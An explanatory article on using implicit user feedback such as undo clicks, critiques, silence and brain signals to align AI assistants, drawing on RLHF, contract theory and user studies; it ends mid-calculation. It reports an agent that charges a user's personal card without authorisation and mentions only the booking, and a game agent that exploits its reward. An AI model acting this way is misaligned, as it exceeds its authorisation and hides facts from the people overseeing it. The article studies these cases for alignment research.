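# Implicit user feedback as a way to align AI: critique, endorsement and veto during everyday use

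## What are implicit critique, endorsement and veto?

Implicit user feedback is evidence of how a person judges an AI system's behaviour, drawn from their actions and reactions during use rather than from requested ratings. Users of chatbots, coding assistants and software agents routinely produce it when they reword a request, delete half a draft, press stop, frown, or carry on with the next task. The subject is part of AI alignment, the effort to keep AI systems consistent with human values, intentions and preferences. Its central question is whether a system can infer from these reactions what its user approves of, objects to or will not allow. Researchers on recommender systems studied a version of this question in the 1990s, and a smaller group has since tried to infer similar judgements from brain activity.

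### A meeting moved without asking

Suppose an assistant with access to a user's calendar finds that two appointments overlap on Thursday. Without being asked, it moves one of them, a meeting with a supplier, to nine o'clock on Friday, and the user gets a notification.

She may click "undo". This is a veto, a reaction that stops or reverses an action. The meeting immediately goes back to Thursday, whether or not the assistant learns anything from the click. The click alone doesn't show why she objected. She may object to Friday, to nine o'clock, to moving this particular supplier's meeting, or to any calendar change she did not request.

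She may type a message instead. This is critique, a reaction showing that something was wrong and sometimes what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts critical messages to large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) into four kinds, following an earlier scheme by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The calendar user could rephrase her wishes ("find a time that suits us both"), say only that the change was wrong, say so and supply the correction ("Friday afternoon, not morning"), or ask for something missing ("did the supplier agree to this?"). None of these moves the meeting until the assistant acts on it. Even "put it back" is a request that the assistant must interpret correctly, which the undo button doesn't require.

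A sigh can also be critique, but it is vaguer. The assistant can detect it only if a microphone or camera is running, and the user may be sighing about the supplier rather than the assistant.

Or she may do nothing, which a designer may take as endorsement, a term that covers both signs of approval and failures to object. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that non-engagement can count as "silent agreement", though a user who missed the notification is just as silent. If she goes on to send the supplier an agenda for Friday, that is better evidence of endorsement. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a method that uses cues like this, with a language model classifying the user's latest message as positive or negative feedback. The model's instructions list words such as "no" and "undo" as typical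 of negative feedback, and "good", "yes" or moving on to the next stage as typical of positive feedback. They also tell it to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral, so the developer decides in advance how the system will take an ambiguous remark.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone deliberately gives as feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a ranking of two answers or a written review. The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. According to *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), people who give implicit feedback are pursuing their own task and may not know that a system uses their behaviour as an assessment, whereas people who give explicit feedback use an interface meant for that purpose and know how the system will interpret their feedback.

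A user can know she is giving feedback without that being her purpose, as with the typed complaint. She writes it deliberately and knows that the assistant will process it, but she writes it to get her meeting moved, and nobody asked her to grade anything. Judged by purpose, the complaint is implicit feedback, and Liu and colleagues treat it that way. Metz and colleagues classify it the same way for a more technical reason. They count a button press or slider value as explicit because software can use it directly as a score, and language, gestures and bodily signals as implicit because a statistical model has to interpret them first. They add that implicit feedback does not have to be unconscious.

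Whether edits count as implicit feedback is more contested. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, puts direct fixes to an agent's work in a "corrective" category and keeps "implicit" for what an agent infers from other actions. Judged by purpose, an edit or an undo is still implicit feedback, since the user makes it to fix her document or calendar rather than to teach the agent. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, point out that some experiments ask participants to teach an agent through their facial expressions, which makes the feedback partly explicit. The same could happen outside the laboratory once users learn that frowning changes what the assistant does.

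### Channels

A reaction's channel, the route by which it reaches the system, limits what it can convey. Speed varies a good deal even within one channel. Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, classified readers' reactions to single words from 600-millisecond stretches of electrical brain activity. Santaniello and colleagues measured blood flow in the front of the brain, where the response lags by about five to seven seconds. The other entries in the table are rough and depend on the product.

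| Channel | What it can express | How fast it arrives | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up text | Critique, often with a reason or a correction; praise | After the user has read the result and typed | Moderate to high, though she may have written anyway |
| Edits and deletions | Critique of an exact passage; endorsement of what she keeps; veto if she deletes everything | Minutes to days | Moderate, and part of the task |
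| Interruptions and undo | Veto, with little about the reason | During the action or soon after | One click, but she has to be watching |
| Silence | Possible endorsement, or inattention | At no definite moment; the designer chooses how long to wait | None |
| Face and gesture | Annoyance, confusion or pleasure, seldom the cause | Usually within seconds | None if spontaneous; requires a camera |
| Brain activity | Signs of a noticed error, surprise or mental workload | Under a second (electrical) or several seconds (blood flow) | No deliberate act, but she has to wear a sensor |

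The feedback channels that reveal the most about a user's reasons tend to require the most effort from the user. Brain activity and facial expressions require no deliberate act, but the system has to work out what the person was reacting to. An interruption takes little effort and has a clear effect, but users can only interrupt if they are following the work.

### Three uses of a reaction

A system can use the undo click in the calendar case to change the action under way or to adapt to this user. It can also combine the click with many other people's clicks to retrain the model everyone uses. How much reliability and speed matter depends on which of these uses the click is put to.

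A user can change an action under way only if she knows about it and reacts in time. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) describe an agent asked to book a conference flight. The company payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card, which it finds saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The user had authorised the flight but not the use of her personal card. She cannot veto the substitution because she does not know about it, and her silence afterwards is not evidence that she would have accepted it.

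An agent that adapts to one user applies her past reactions to new situations, which risks turning a judgement about one occasion into a standing rule. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, a traveller says that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent stores this trade-off and applies it to later trips, and the traveller keeps accepting it even when a shorter journey to the airport has come to matter more to her. Her repeated acceptance strengthens the default without showing that it still suits her. Long and Chilton propose that the agent ask whether to keep the trade-off for future trips.

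Developers can wait weeks to retrain a shared model, so slow feedback channels are good enough. Feedback from many users helps average out random errors, but not errors that most users share. Developers also have to separate reactions that reveal a fault in the assistant from those that reveal a personal taste, because one person's dislike of Friday mornings shouldn't change everybody's calendar.

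### Rewards, raters and the gap after release

Most proposals for retraining rely on reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they are followed by high reward and less likely when followed by low reward. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action or word. For the calendar assistant, the policy takes in the state of the calendar and selects whether to move the meeting, ask first, or leave it alone. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

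No one knows how to write down the reward function r for good calendar management. Metz and colleagues observe that in many real problems, defining the reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses an estimate of it. Typically, paid raters compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of an output, and then train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

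A reaction during use can go through the same process after an extra step, which Metz and colleagues describe as translating a measurement m into a pair (T, r), where T is the behaviour the feedback is about and r is its value. A thumbs-down on an answer is trivial to translate, because T is the answer and r is −1. For the undo click, r is presumably negative, but T could be the choice of Friday or the decision to act without asking, which call for different corrections. For a sigh, software must first detect the sigh and establish that the assistant caused it. Mistakes in this step enter the reward model's training data as if they were the user's opinions.

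Implicit feedback is worth using despite this because rater comparisons leave out useful information. Gherman and Zander describe these comparisons as delayed, since raters judge a finished output, and sparse, since a rating or ranking carries no explanation. They also report that developers screen and train raters to agree with each other and with experts. This makes the data consistent, but presumably also filters out some of the differences between people that a personal assistant would need to know about. Long and Chilton object that users often do not know what they want until they see what the system produces, so comparisons made before release cannot include those preferences.

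Asking users directly for feedback helps only a little. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction. Reactions during use are far more plentiful, but they are not a random sample either. Developers choose what raters judge, whereas people who volunteer feedback choose for themselves, as Metz and colleagues stress, and someone who reacts probably feels strongly.

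### From search engines to brain signals

Oard and Kim (1998), in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, made the same argument about effort for systems that suggest articles or films. Rating things takes mental effort, so people do little of it. Oard and Kim proposed inferring something like a rating from behaviour, and grouped the useful behaviours into examination (selecting, reading time, buying), retention (saving, printing, deleting) and reference (replying, linking, quoting). Deletion stood out as negative evidence. If a mail program keeps messages by default, deleting one suggests that the user values it less than those she keeps.

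Early tests gave mixed support. Kelly and Teevan (2003), in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, review a 1994 study by Morita and Shinoda in which eight people spent six weeks reading and rating every article in their newsgroups. People spent longer on articles they found interesting. Selecting the articles they read for more than 20 seconds found 30% of the interesting ones, and 70% of the articles selected were interesting. Saving or copying an article had no relation to interest, though it looks like a clearer endorsement than reading time. In a later study of 75 students browsing the web, time on a page and total scrolling were associated with high ratings, but the number of mouse clicks was not. Kelly and Teevan found link analysis most impressive. It is the basis of Google's PageRank and treats a link from one web page to another as an endorsement by the link's author.

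Chatbots give users few links to click, so researchers have looked for other signs of what users prefer. Chang and colleagues recorded crowd workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where they looked while they asked language models questions, then predicted which of two answers each worker preferred. Predictions based only on the text were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%.

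Brain signals came into the subject from medicine. Brouwer et al. explain that brain-computer interfaces were traditionally meant for paralysed people, who would deliberately produce brain signals to control a device. In *Towards Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Zander and Kothe (2011) proposed also using spontaneous brain activity, so that a machine could respond to a person's mental state without any effort on their part. A passive brain-computer interface estimates a mental state from activity the person is not trying to control. In the calendar case, it might detect, before the user reached for the mouse, that she had noticed an error.

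### A strong claim and a modest one

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, has since made a much larger claim. Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how* quotes him calling his group's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem" on a 2026 podcast. The hosts are more cautious in their summary, Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*, where they write that passive interfaces "may offer the most concrete path" to a solution. The argument is that continuous neural feedback could provide far more information for training than occasional ratings. Zander has a stake in this claim because he co-founded Zander Labs, which works on the technology.

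For the claim to be true, the signal would have to show, outside the laboratory, whether a person approves or disapproves of a particular action, and a reaction lasting a fraction of a second would have to reflect what the person values after thinking it over. More feedback alone would not be enough. The claim in Gherman and Zander's research paper is more cautious than the one in the podcast. They write that such signals could potentially augment or replace explicit feedback, and they call their experiments preliminary steps.

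The modest claim is that reactions are a noisy source of feedback, useful alongside ratings, instructions and questions to the user. Kelly and Teevan took a similar view in 2003, arguing that implicit measures can be useful but are not inherently so, and that combining them with explicit ratings gives a more accurate picture of what a person wants. The success of link analysis and click data supports the modest claim for systems that rank documents. There is less evidence for it in assistants that act, which can move a meeting or charge the wrong card if they misread a reaction.

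## Why not write down values and tolerances in advance?

An assistant that misreads a reaction can move the wrong meeting, so an alternative is to tell it beforehand what it may do. The calendar user could write that supplier meetings must not move and that nothing else may move without her consent. Researchers have given four main reasons to expect such instructions to fall short: specifications have gaps, optimisation can cause harm in those gaps, values depend on the situation, and preferences change through use. Some of these reasons are much weaker than they first appear.

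### Contracts have gaps too

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, which real contracts almost never do. The paper's example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

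Contracts have gaps for several reasons, most of which have a counterpart in AI. Nobody can think of every contingency. OpenAI's researchers did not foresee that an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game would circle the targets and never finish the race. Working out the terms also takes effort that the parties may prefer to save. The parties care about some things that no court could verify, just as AI designers care about some rewards that they have no method for training on. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

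They also take a warning from economics about rewarding only what is easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to score, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a calendar assistant rewarded for removing overlapping appointments, which are easy to count, would move meetings too readily because the reward would leave out things that are harder to measure, such as a supplier's goodwill.

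However, contracts work despite their gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things. A robot with the same reward and no access to those norms would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to draw on outside norms to fill the gaps. A language model trained on a lot of human writing has presumably already learned that people mind broken vases.

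Outside norms help less when the case is unusual or the question is personal. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or the patients might hold the vase sacred. No general norm settles whether this user minds nine o'clock on a Friday. Some of what is left unspecified can therefore come only from the people concerned, but that does not mean they must supply it by reacting to mistakes.

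### Features that the objective leaves out

Many gaps are harmless. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when they do harm. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each of which the human values. Her utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C also rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches that limit, improving one attribute means giving up some of another. The human gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the robot raises the proxy as far as possible.

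If this process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little more, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. The main theorem identifies when it is a disaster, and it has two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with U(s) ≥ u is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition.
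- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes the human's utility down to any level, however low. Compactness is also necessary, because without it the result does not hold for some incomplete proxies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers use the sum of revenue and quality as the proxy. The states below are a worked example with that utility function and limit.

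| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation raises true utility at first. Between the second row and the third, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls back to its starting value, and the state that maximises the proxy is worse than the starting point. The loss is modest here because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would also use up the budget, so it wouldn't help the proxy. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can fall much further.

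Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, which is 1/(2sᵢ) in this example. At the start, revenue and quality have a sensitivity of 1/2 and the other two attributes only 1/14, so the designers named the right pair. Optimizing the proxy then raised revenue and quality, which lowered their sensitivity. All four sensitivities are equal in the second row, and by the third the order has reversed, so the proxy now names the wrong pair.

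They propose that the human check the state at regular intervals and either switch the robot off or give it a new proxy built on the attributes that are most sensitive at that moment. They prove that this brings steady improvement until the leading sensitivities are equal, if the robot neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than the human can respond. If the robot may waste resources, the best result the human can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off immediately.

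Switching the robot off is a veto, and it has a clear role in the proof. But to write the new proxy, the human has to know which attributes matter most in the current state, and an undo click conveys much less than that. Another remedy, which needs no feedback, is to forbid the robot to change any unmentioned attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this prevents the problem in theory, but they expect it to be hard in practice, because the robot would have to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

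The theorem's relevance to today's assistants is debatable, because it assumes unlimited optimisation and a proxy that gives the omitted features no weight. An assistant that moves one meeting is not optimising without limit, and a reward model trained on people's overall judgements probably gives at least a little weight to most things they care about. But a little weight may not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward an instrumental goal, something worth having only as a means to a terminal goal. In its main example, reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward M but commits the agent to a very long time in another state, so the average reward from pursuing it is low. The agent can collect an average proxy reward of M/20 by staying at the instrumental goal, so a policy that maximises average proxy reward stays there, even though the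 proxy gives the terminal goal its full reward.

### Values that depend on the situation

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that even a complete list of values would not tell a system what to do, because what a value requires varies with the situation. People interpret the same value differently. One person takes fairness to mean improving the position of the worst-off, while another takes it to mean treating like cases alike. The actions that serve a value also depend on the setting. If fairness means improving the position of the worst-off, a lender should above all avoid approving loans that people can't repay, while a hospital should above all avoid missing a diagnosis. People also rank values differently, as disputes over hate speech and free speech show.

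They give a hypothetical example of how this distorts RLHF. A rater chooses between two answers to a question about coping with stress, one practical and one sympathetic. She is under acute stress and picks the sympathetic one. The training process doesn't record her state, so it treats her choice as a general preference for sympathy over practical advice.

They conclude that defining a value concretely before the situation arises is difficult and perhaps impossible. It does seem difficult, but it doesn't follow that it is impossible. Their own contrast between lending and medicine is a rule with two conditions, which they wrote down in advance. They also concede that situations have much in common and that designers need not treat each one separately. Their argument shows that written rules need many conditions and that the people who write them will miss some.

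Arzberger and colleagues do not favour implicit feedback either. They want systems to ask users, during use, about their situation and the values behind their judgements. They criticise implicit annotation because it hides the reasons for a judgement, and an undo click hides them too.

### Preferences that form during use

The user's preferences may be unsettled as well as hard to write down in enough detail. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the assumption that preferences are settled, and describe them as layered, changing and partly constructed through interaction. The layers run from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values, and they can conflict. The calendar user may want her Friday morning free and also want to be someone who never keeps a supplier waiting.

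The evidence reviewed comes mostly from psychology and economics. People often plan to wait for a larger reward while both options are distant, then take the smaller one once it is available. Hunger and scarcity change what they choose. They favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Choosing something can make people value it more, and their stated preferences depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options.

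If preferences work like this, a settings page completed on the first day partly shapes the answers it collects. The user may have no view about automatic rescheduling until an assistant has rescheduled something. This fits Long and Chilton's observation that people often discover what they want by seeing what a system produces.

Some preferences are more stable than others, however. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, so a firm objection to an assistant forwarding one's medical letters will probably survive a few weeks of use. They also describe abstract values as relatively persistent, so those values are better suited to written principles than a taste in meeting times is.

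Constructed preferences are also a problem for implicit feedback. If asking about a preference can change it, so can acting on a guess and watching how the user reacts. A system might even win approval by changing what its user wants. For example, a user who has come to accept Friday meetings may have a preference that the assistant helped create.

### How much intervention will people accept?

A user can share an assistant's aims entirely and still dislike the way it helps. Intervention tolerance is how much unrequested action, interruption or asking for confirmation a person accepts in a given situation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides preferences about assistants that act unasked into five categories: timing, priorities among task areas, autonomy, communication style and adaptation to context. Its examples include notifying someone about deliveries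 only after 6pm on weekdays and always asking before purchases over $50.

These examples are good written rules, so it is possible to specify tolerance. But the categories interact, which makes this difficult. The same user may want brief reminders, only at natural breaks, and still expect the assistant to ask before it acts.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured some of this variation among programmers. Eighteen participants each completed three coding tasks of up to 30 minutes, using a different version of an AI assistant for each. One version essentially responded only when prompted. Another sent messages and edited code unasked. A third did the same but also showed where in the file it was working and let users hold separate conversations about particular lines.

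The assistant acted without being asked 398 times. Participants engaged with 212 of these actions (53.3%), found 48 disruptive (12.1%), and ignored or failed to notice the other 138 (34.7%). On a seven-point scale of disruption, they rated the prompt-only version 1.56, the plain proactive version 4.61, and the proactive version with visible presence 3.78. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant. Proactive help also saved effort, since participants took about 19 or 20 seconds to make sense of each exchange with the proactive versions, compared with 34.5 seconds for the prompt-only one.

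Timing made a large difference to whether participants engaged. They engaged with 73.1% of the interventions that followed a change to several lines and 66.7% of those that followed running the program. They ignored about half of those that came after they finished a block of code, which often just acknowledged the code and offered more help. Disruption also varied by activity. Debugging made up 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions, while writing new code made up 38% of interactions and 33% of disruptions. Participants differed even at the same moment in the work. After a program error, three welcomed unasked feedback and two opposed it.

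The assistant also tried to infer from behaviour when someone wanted help, and it was sometimes wrong. It treated a new comment in the code as a possible request, but one participant wrote comments as notes to herself. It treated selected text as a sign of interest, but some people select text to keep their place. It treated a pause as a moment of low mental effort, but participants were often thinking hard when they paused. Still, participants engaged with 69.2% of the interventions that followed a comment. Comments were a useful cue on average but misleading for particular people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to adapt to individuals.

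*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger reaction against interruption in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. The assistant, PEARL, retrieved expert explanations and other players' solutions, and by default it commented every time a player added a link to the board. Ten participants with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with an existing tool that showed other players' solutions without explaining them. At least five minimised or abandoned PEARL. Average frustration was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the existing tool.

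Four of the ten players complained specifically about being interrupted with help they hadn't asked for. They rarely objected to the content of the help, and several valued the same explanations when they had asked for them. But three players found the answers generic or repetitive, and one lost trust when PEARL commented on a piece he had already removed. The study can't separate the effect of interruption from these faults or from other differences between the two tools.

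Skill and progress seem to matter as well. One player wanted a full explanation when far from a solution and only a hint when close, and another thought PEARL revealed too much on easier levels. But all ten participants were trained in computer science, so the study can't show much about how novices and experts differ. Neither experiment tested stakes, because little is at risk in a coding exercise or a puzzle. The $50 purchase rule is a plausible example of how stakes matter, not a measured result.

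A simple written rule, "wait until asked", would have satisfied the four who complained in the PEARL study. But some of Pu and colleagues' programmers found the prompt-only assistant too passive, including one who expected immediate comments on failed tests. A single default will annoy someone, though users could choose their own.

### The case for writing things down

Written settings would matter less if assistants could reliably learn these tolerances from users' reactions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with four simulated users, played by a language model and based on anonymised television comedy characters. Each user had settings for 14 preferences, such as how much autonomy to allow, in both work and personal life. Over 99 sessions, the users expressed these preferences only by reacting to the agent, and five scripted events each changed one preference.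 The agents then had to pick the right setting in new tasks.

The agents learned very little. Random choice would have been right 45.2% of the time, and agents with no memory were right 49.6% of the time. Three memory systems that search past conversations did no better, at about 50%, while one that keeps a running summary file reached 59.2%. Human annotators judged that the users' reactions conveyed the preference in 99.3% of a sample of sessions, so the signal was clear enough. The search-based systems tended to retrieve the subject of an earlier task without the user's reaction to it. Where a user's work and personal settings differed, agents using the summary file applied one context's setting to the other in 26.9% of cases.

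When the researchers told the agents the correct preference, the agents chose correctly 96–100% of the time. This is good evidence for written rules, with two large reservations. First, the researchers supplied the right setting for that context and date at the moment of the decision, whereas a real user would have to fill in 28 settings herself and remember to revise them. Second, the simulated users had definite settings by design, and Kanwal and Tran doubt that real people do. The agents also did not always act on a setting they knew. For five settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, a language-model judge considered the reply adequate after only 60% of correct choices, compared with 95% for the rest.

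People can also inspect written rules. A user can read "always ask before purchases over $50" and check whether the assistant complied. If the assistant has instead absorbed a tendency from her past reactions, she has no rule to read and may not know the tendency exists until the assistant does something odd.

More importantly, a rule can forbid a harmful act before it has ever happened, whereas a user can give feedback only once there is something to react to. In Long and Chilton's flight example, the user can object only after the agent has charged her personal card, but an instruction to use only the company account would have ruled out the charge. Advance rules matter even more for acts such as sending a large payment or deleting the only copy of a file, where no later correction may help. These rules need to cover only the acts that must not happen. However, a rule strict enough to prevent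 a rare disaster usually also requires confirmation in many harmless cases, which uses up the user's tolerance.

Users can revise rules through conversation without waiting for a pattern to appear in their behaviour. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) propose that users and support agents discuss goals and values directly. They point out that behavioural data reflects what a person does now or did before. Someone who wants to start exercising has no record of exercising for a system to learn from, but she can say that she wants to start. They also argue that conversation makes the agent easier to understand and carries less risk of covert manipulation. Their evidence is a focus-group study of how people respond to such dialogues, so it doesn't show that dialogue produces better alignment than learning from behaviour.

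Their main example still begins with a user's reaction. John, who has given the agent an exercise schedule, grows tired of it and complains. The agent asks whether he has lost motivation, learns that he wants more variety, and adds swimming. His complaint is critique in the ordinary sense. The dialogue works because the agent asks what he means by it.

### Correction during use and the cost of asking

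Users need to correct an AI during use, as well as instruct it in advance, because some gaps in the instructions are personal, a good objective can go out of date as the system pursues it, and people revise their views once they see results. But these reasons don't require the correction to be implicit. Parties to a contract renegotiate by talking to each other, the human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model deliberately issues a new objective, and Arzberger and colleagues want users to explain themselves.

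The case for implicit feedback depends on how much asking would disrupt the user. Asking about a large payment is worth the interruption. Asking a programmer whether she wants a suggestion now or in two minutes usually isn't, because the question itself interrupts her. A reaction she would have had anyway gives the assistant evidence without another interruption, provided that the assistant can work out what the reaction means.

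## What can be inferred from a reaction, or from silence?

When a user clicks "undo", software can only infer why, by comparing preferences that would have made the click likely with preferences under which she would probably have left the change alone. Silence can also be evidence if some preferences make it more likely than others. Both inferences rely on a model of how people react, and most of the errors come from that model.

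### Reactions as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model for many kinds of reaction, developed mainly with robots in mind. It assumes that a person has a true reward function r, which here scores a whole course of events. Her reaction is a choice from a set of options C, and she tends to choose options whose outcomes score highly. The probability that she chooses option c is

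P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates each option into a course of events, because r assigns no score to a button press as such. When the calendar assistant moves a meeting, "undo" translates into a meeting on Thursday and doing nothing translates into a meeting at nine on Friday.

The number β describes how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, so her reaction is no evidence about r. When β is large, she almost always picks the best option, so each reaction tightly constrains r. If Thursday is worth one unit more to her than Friday, she clicks "undo" 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough, which fall short of the best by some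 amount on average.

The system learns from a reaction using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed reaction under that function, and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of a reaction depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, so a careful user who slightly prefers Thursday can click "undo" as often as a careless user who strongly prefers it. Clicks alone therefore can't show how much someone minds.

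### Stops, corrections and inaction

If a person's only control over a robot is to stop it, she can either halt it where it is or do nothing and let it complete its planned path. Stopping it is therefore evidence that she would rather it stay there than carry out the rest of the plan. Jeon and colleagues take this idea from the off-switch game, an earlier model with a single action, and extend it to a sequence of actions.

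When a user doesn't stop an AI's plan, this suggests she preferred the plan to stopping, but the plan may still be mediocre. If the AI moves her meeting to Friday and she leaves it there, she might have liked Monday much better, since her silence means at most that the change wasn't bad enough to undo.

A correction conveys more because the person had more options. In *Learning Robot Objectives* (2017), people push a robot arm while it is moving. If the robot treats the push as a disturbance, it returns to its original path and the person has to keep pushing. She has to push much less if the robot treats the push as evidence about its objective. Jeon and colleagues define her options as every push she could have made at that moment. Each push corresponds to a new path, which bends the original smoothly through the new position and keeps the same start and end. The robot infers that she prefers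 the path she produced to the paths that other pushes would have produced.

What the assistant infers can depend heavily on which options it assumes the user considered. Suppose the calendar user drags Friday's meeting from nine to three. If the assistant assumes that she compared only those two times, it infers that she prefers three to nine. If it assumes that she compared every free slot in the week, it also infers that she prefers Friday at three to any time on Monday, which may be false if she never looked at Monday. The assistant can't observe what she considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

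The type of reaction a person chooses can also be evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or turn the robot off. In one layout every correction led through lava, so turning the robot off was the best choice. A robot that considered the corrections the person could have made but didn't became more confident that lava was bad, and it chose better paths in new layouts. But a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate performed badly when the simulated person picked the type of reaction at random. A user who presses stop because she can't find the edit button would presumably mislead an assistant in the same way.

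### A car that learns when its driver takes over

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, trained a model car on both stops and silence. An expert watches the car drive, takes over when its driving is no longer good enough, steers it to safety and hands back control. Their algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), labels the steps of each run according to when the expert took over:

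- The car's earlier steps are good enough, because the expert let them pass.
- The car's last 15 steps before the takeover, about three metres of driving, are bad.
- The expert's own steps are examples to imitate.

EIL then fits a cost function Q(s, a), which estimates how undesirable action a is in state s. Training pushes the cost of good-enough steps below a threshold B and the cost of bad steps above it. Wherever the expert was driving, training also gives her action a lower cost than the alternatives. The car then drives again, choosing the lowest-cost action in each state. The expert intervenes where necessary, and EIL adds the new data to the old.

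The most useful comparison is with HG-DAgger, an existing method in which the expert also takes over at will but the car learns only from the expert's steps. In simulation, EIL needed fewer samples than HG-DAgger and two other methods in a straight hallway and on a right turn. The results were more mixed for a right turn with a real one-tenth-scale car.

| Method | Expert samples before the car reliably avoided collisions | Total samples | Jerkiness of final steering |
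|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Copying full demonstrations | Not achieved with 1,680 | 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

On the real car, learning from silence produced smoother steering but didn't prevent collisions any sooner. An expert rescuing a car steers sharply, so a car that copies only rescues learns to weave. With EIL, the car also learned that smooth driving was acceptable from the stretches where the expert didn't intervene. Spencer and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a car can learn a near-optimal policy from stops alone, without seeing what the expert would have done instead.

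Silence was informative here because the expert was watching. Spencer and colleagues told her to intervene as consistently as possible, judging by collisions and jerky steering. In simulation, an expert who intervened too readily wasted effort, while one who was too passive taught the car almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that supervisors must still stay alert, and they left the study of less consistent experts to later work.

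### How much is silence worth?

Inattention can be added to the calculation. Suppose that an assistant's action has a 0.80 probability of being acceptable to the user. When she is watching, she stops 90% of bad actions and, by mistake or on a whim, 5% of acceptable ones. If she is always watching and does nothing, the probability that the action was acceptable is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.76 / 0.78 ≈ 0.97.

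If she watches only 20% of the time, she stops 18% of bad actions and 1% of acceptable ones, so she is silent after most actions of either kind.

| | Always watching | Watching 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of silence after an acceptable action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
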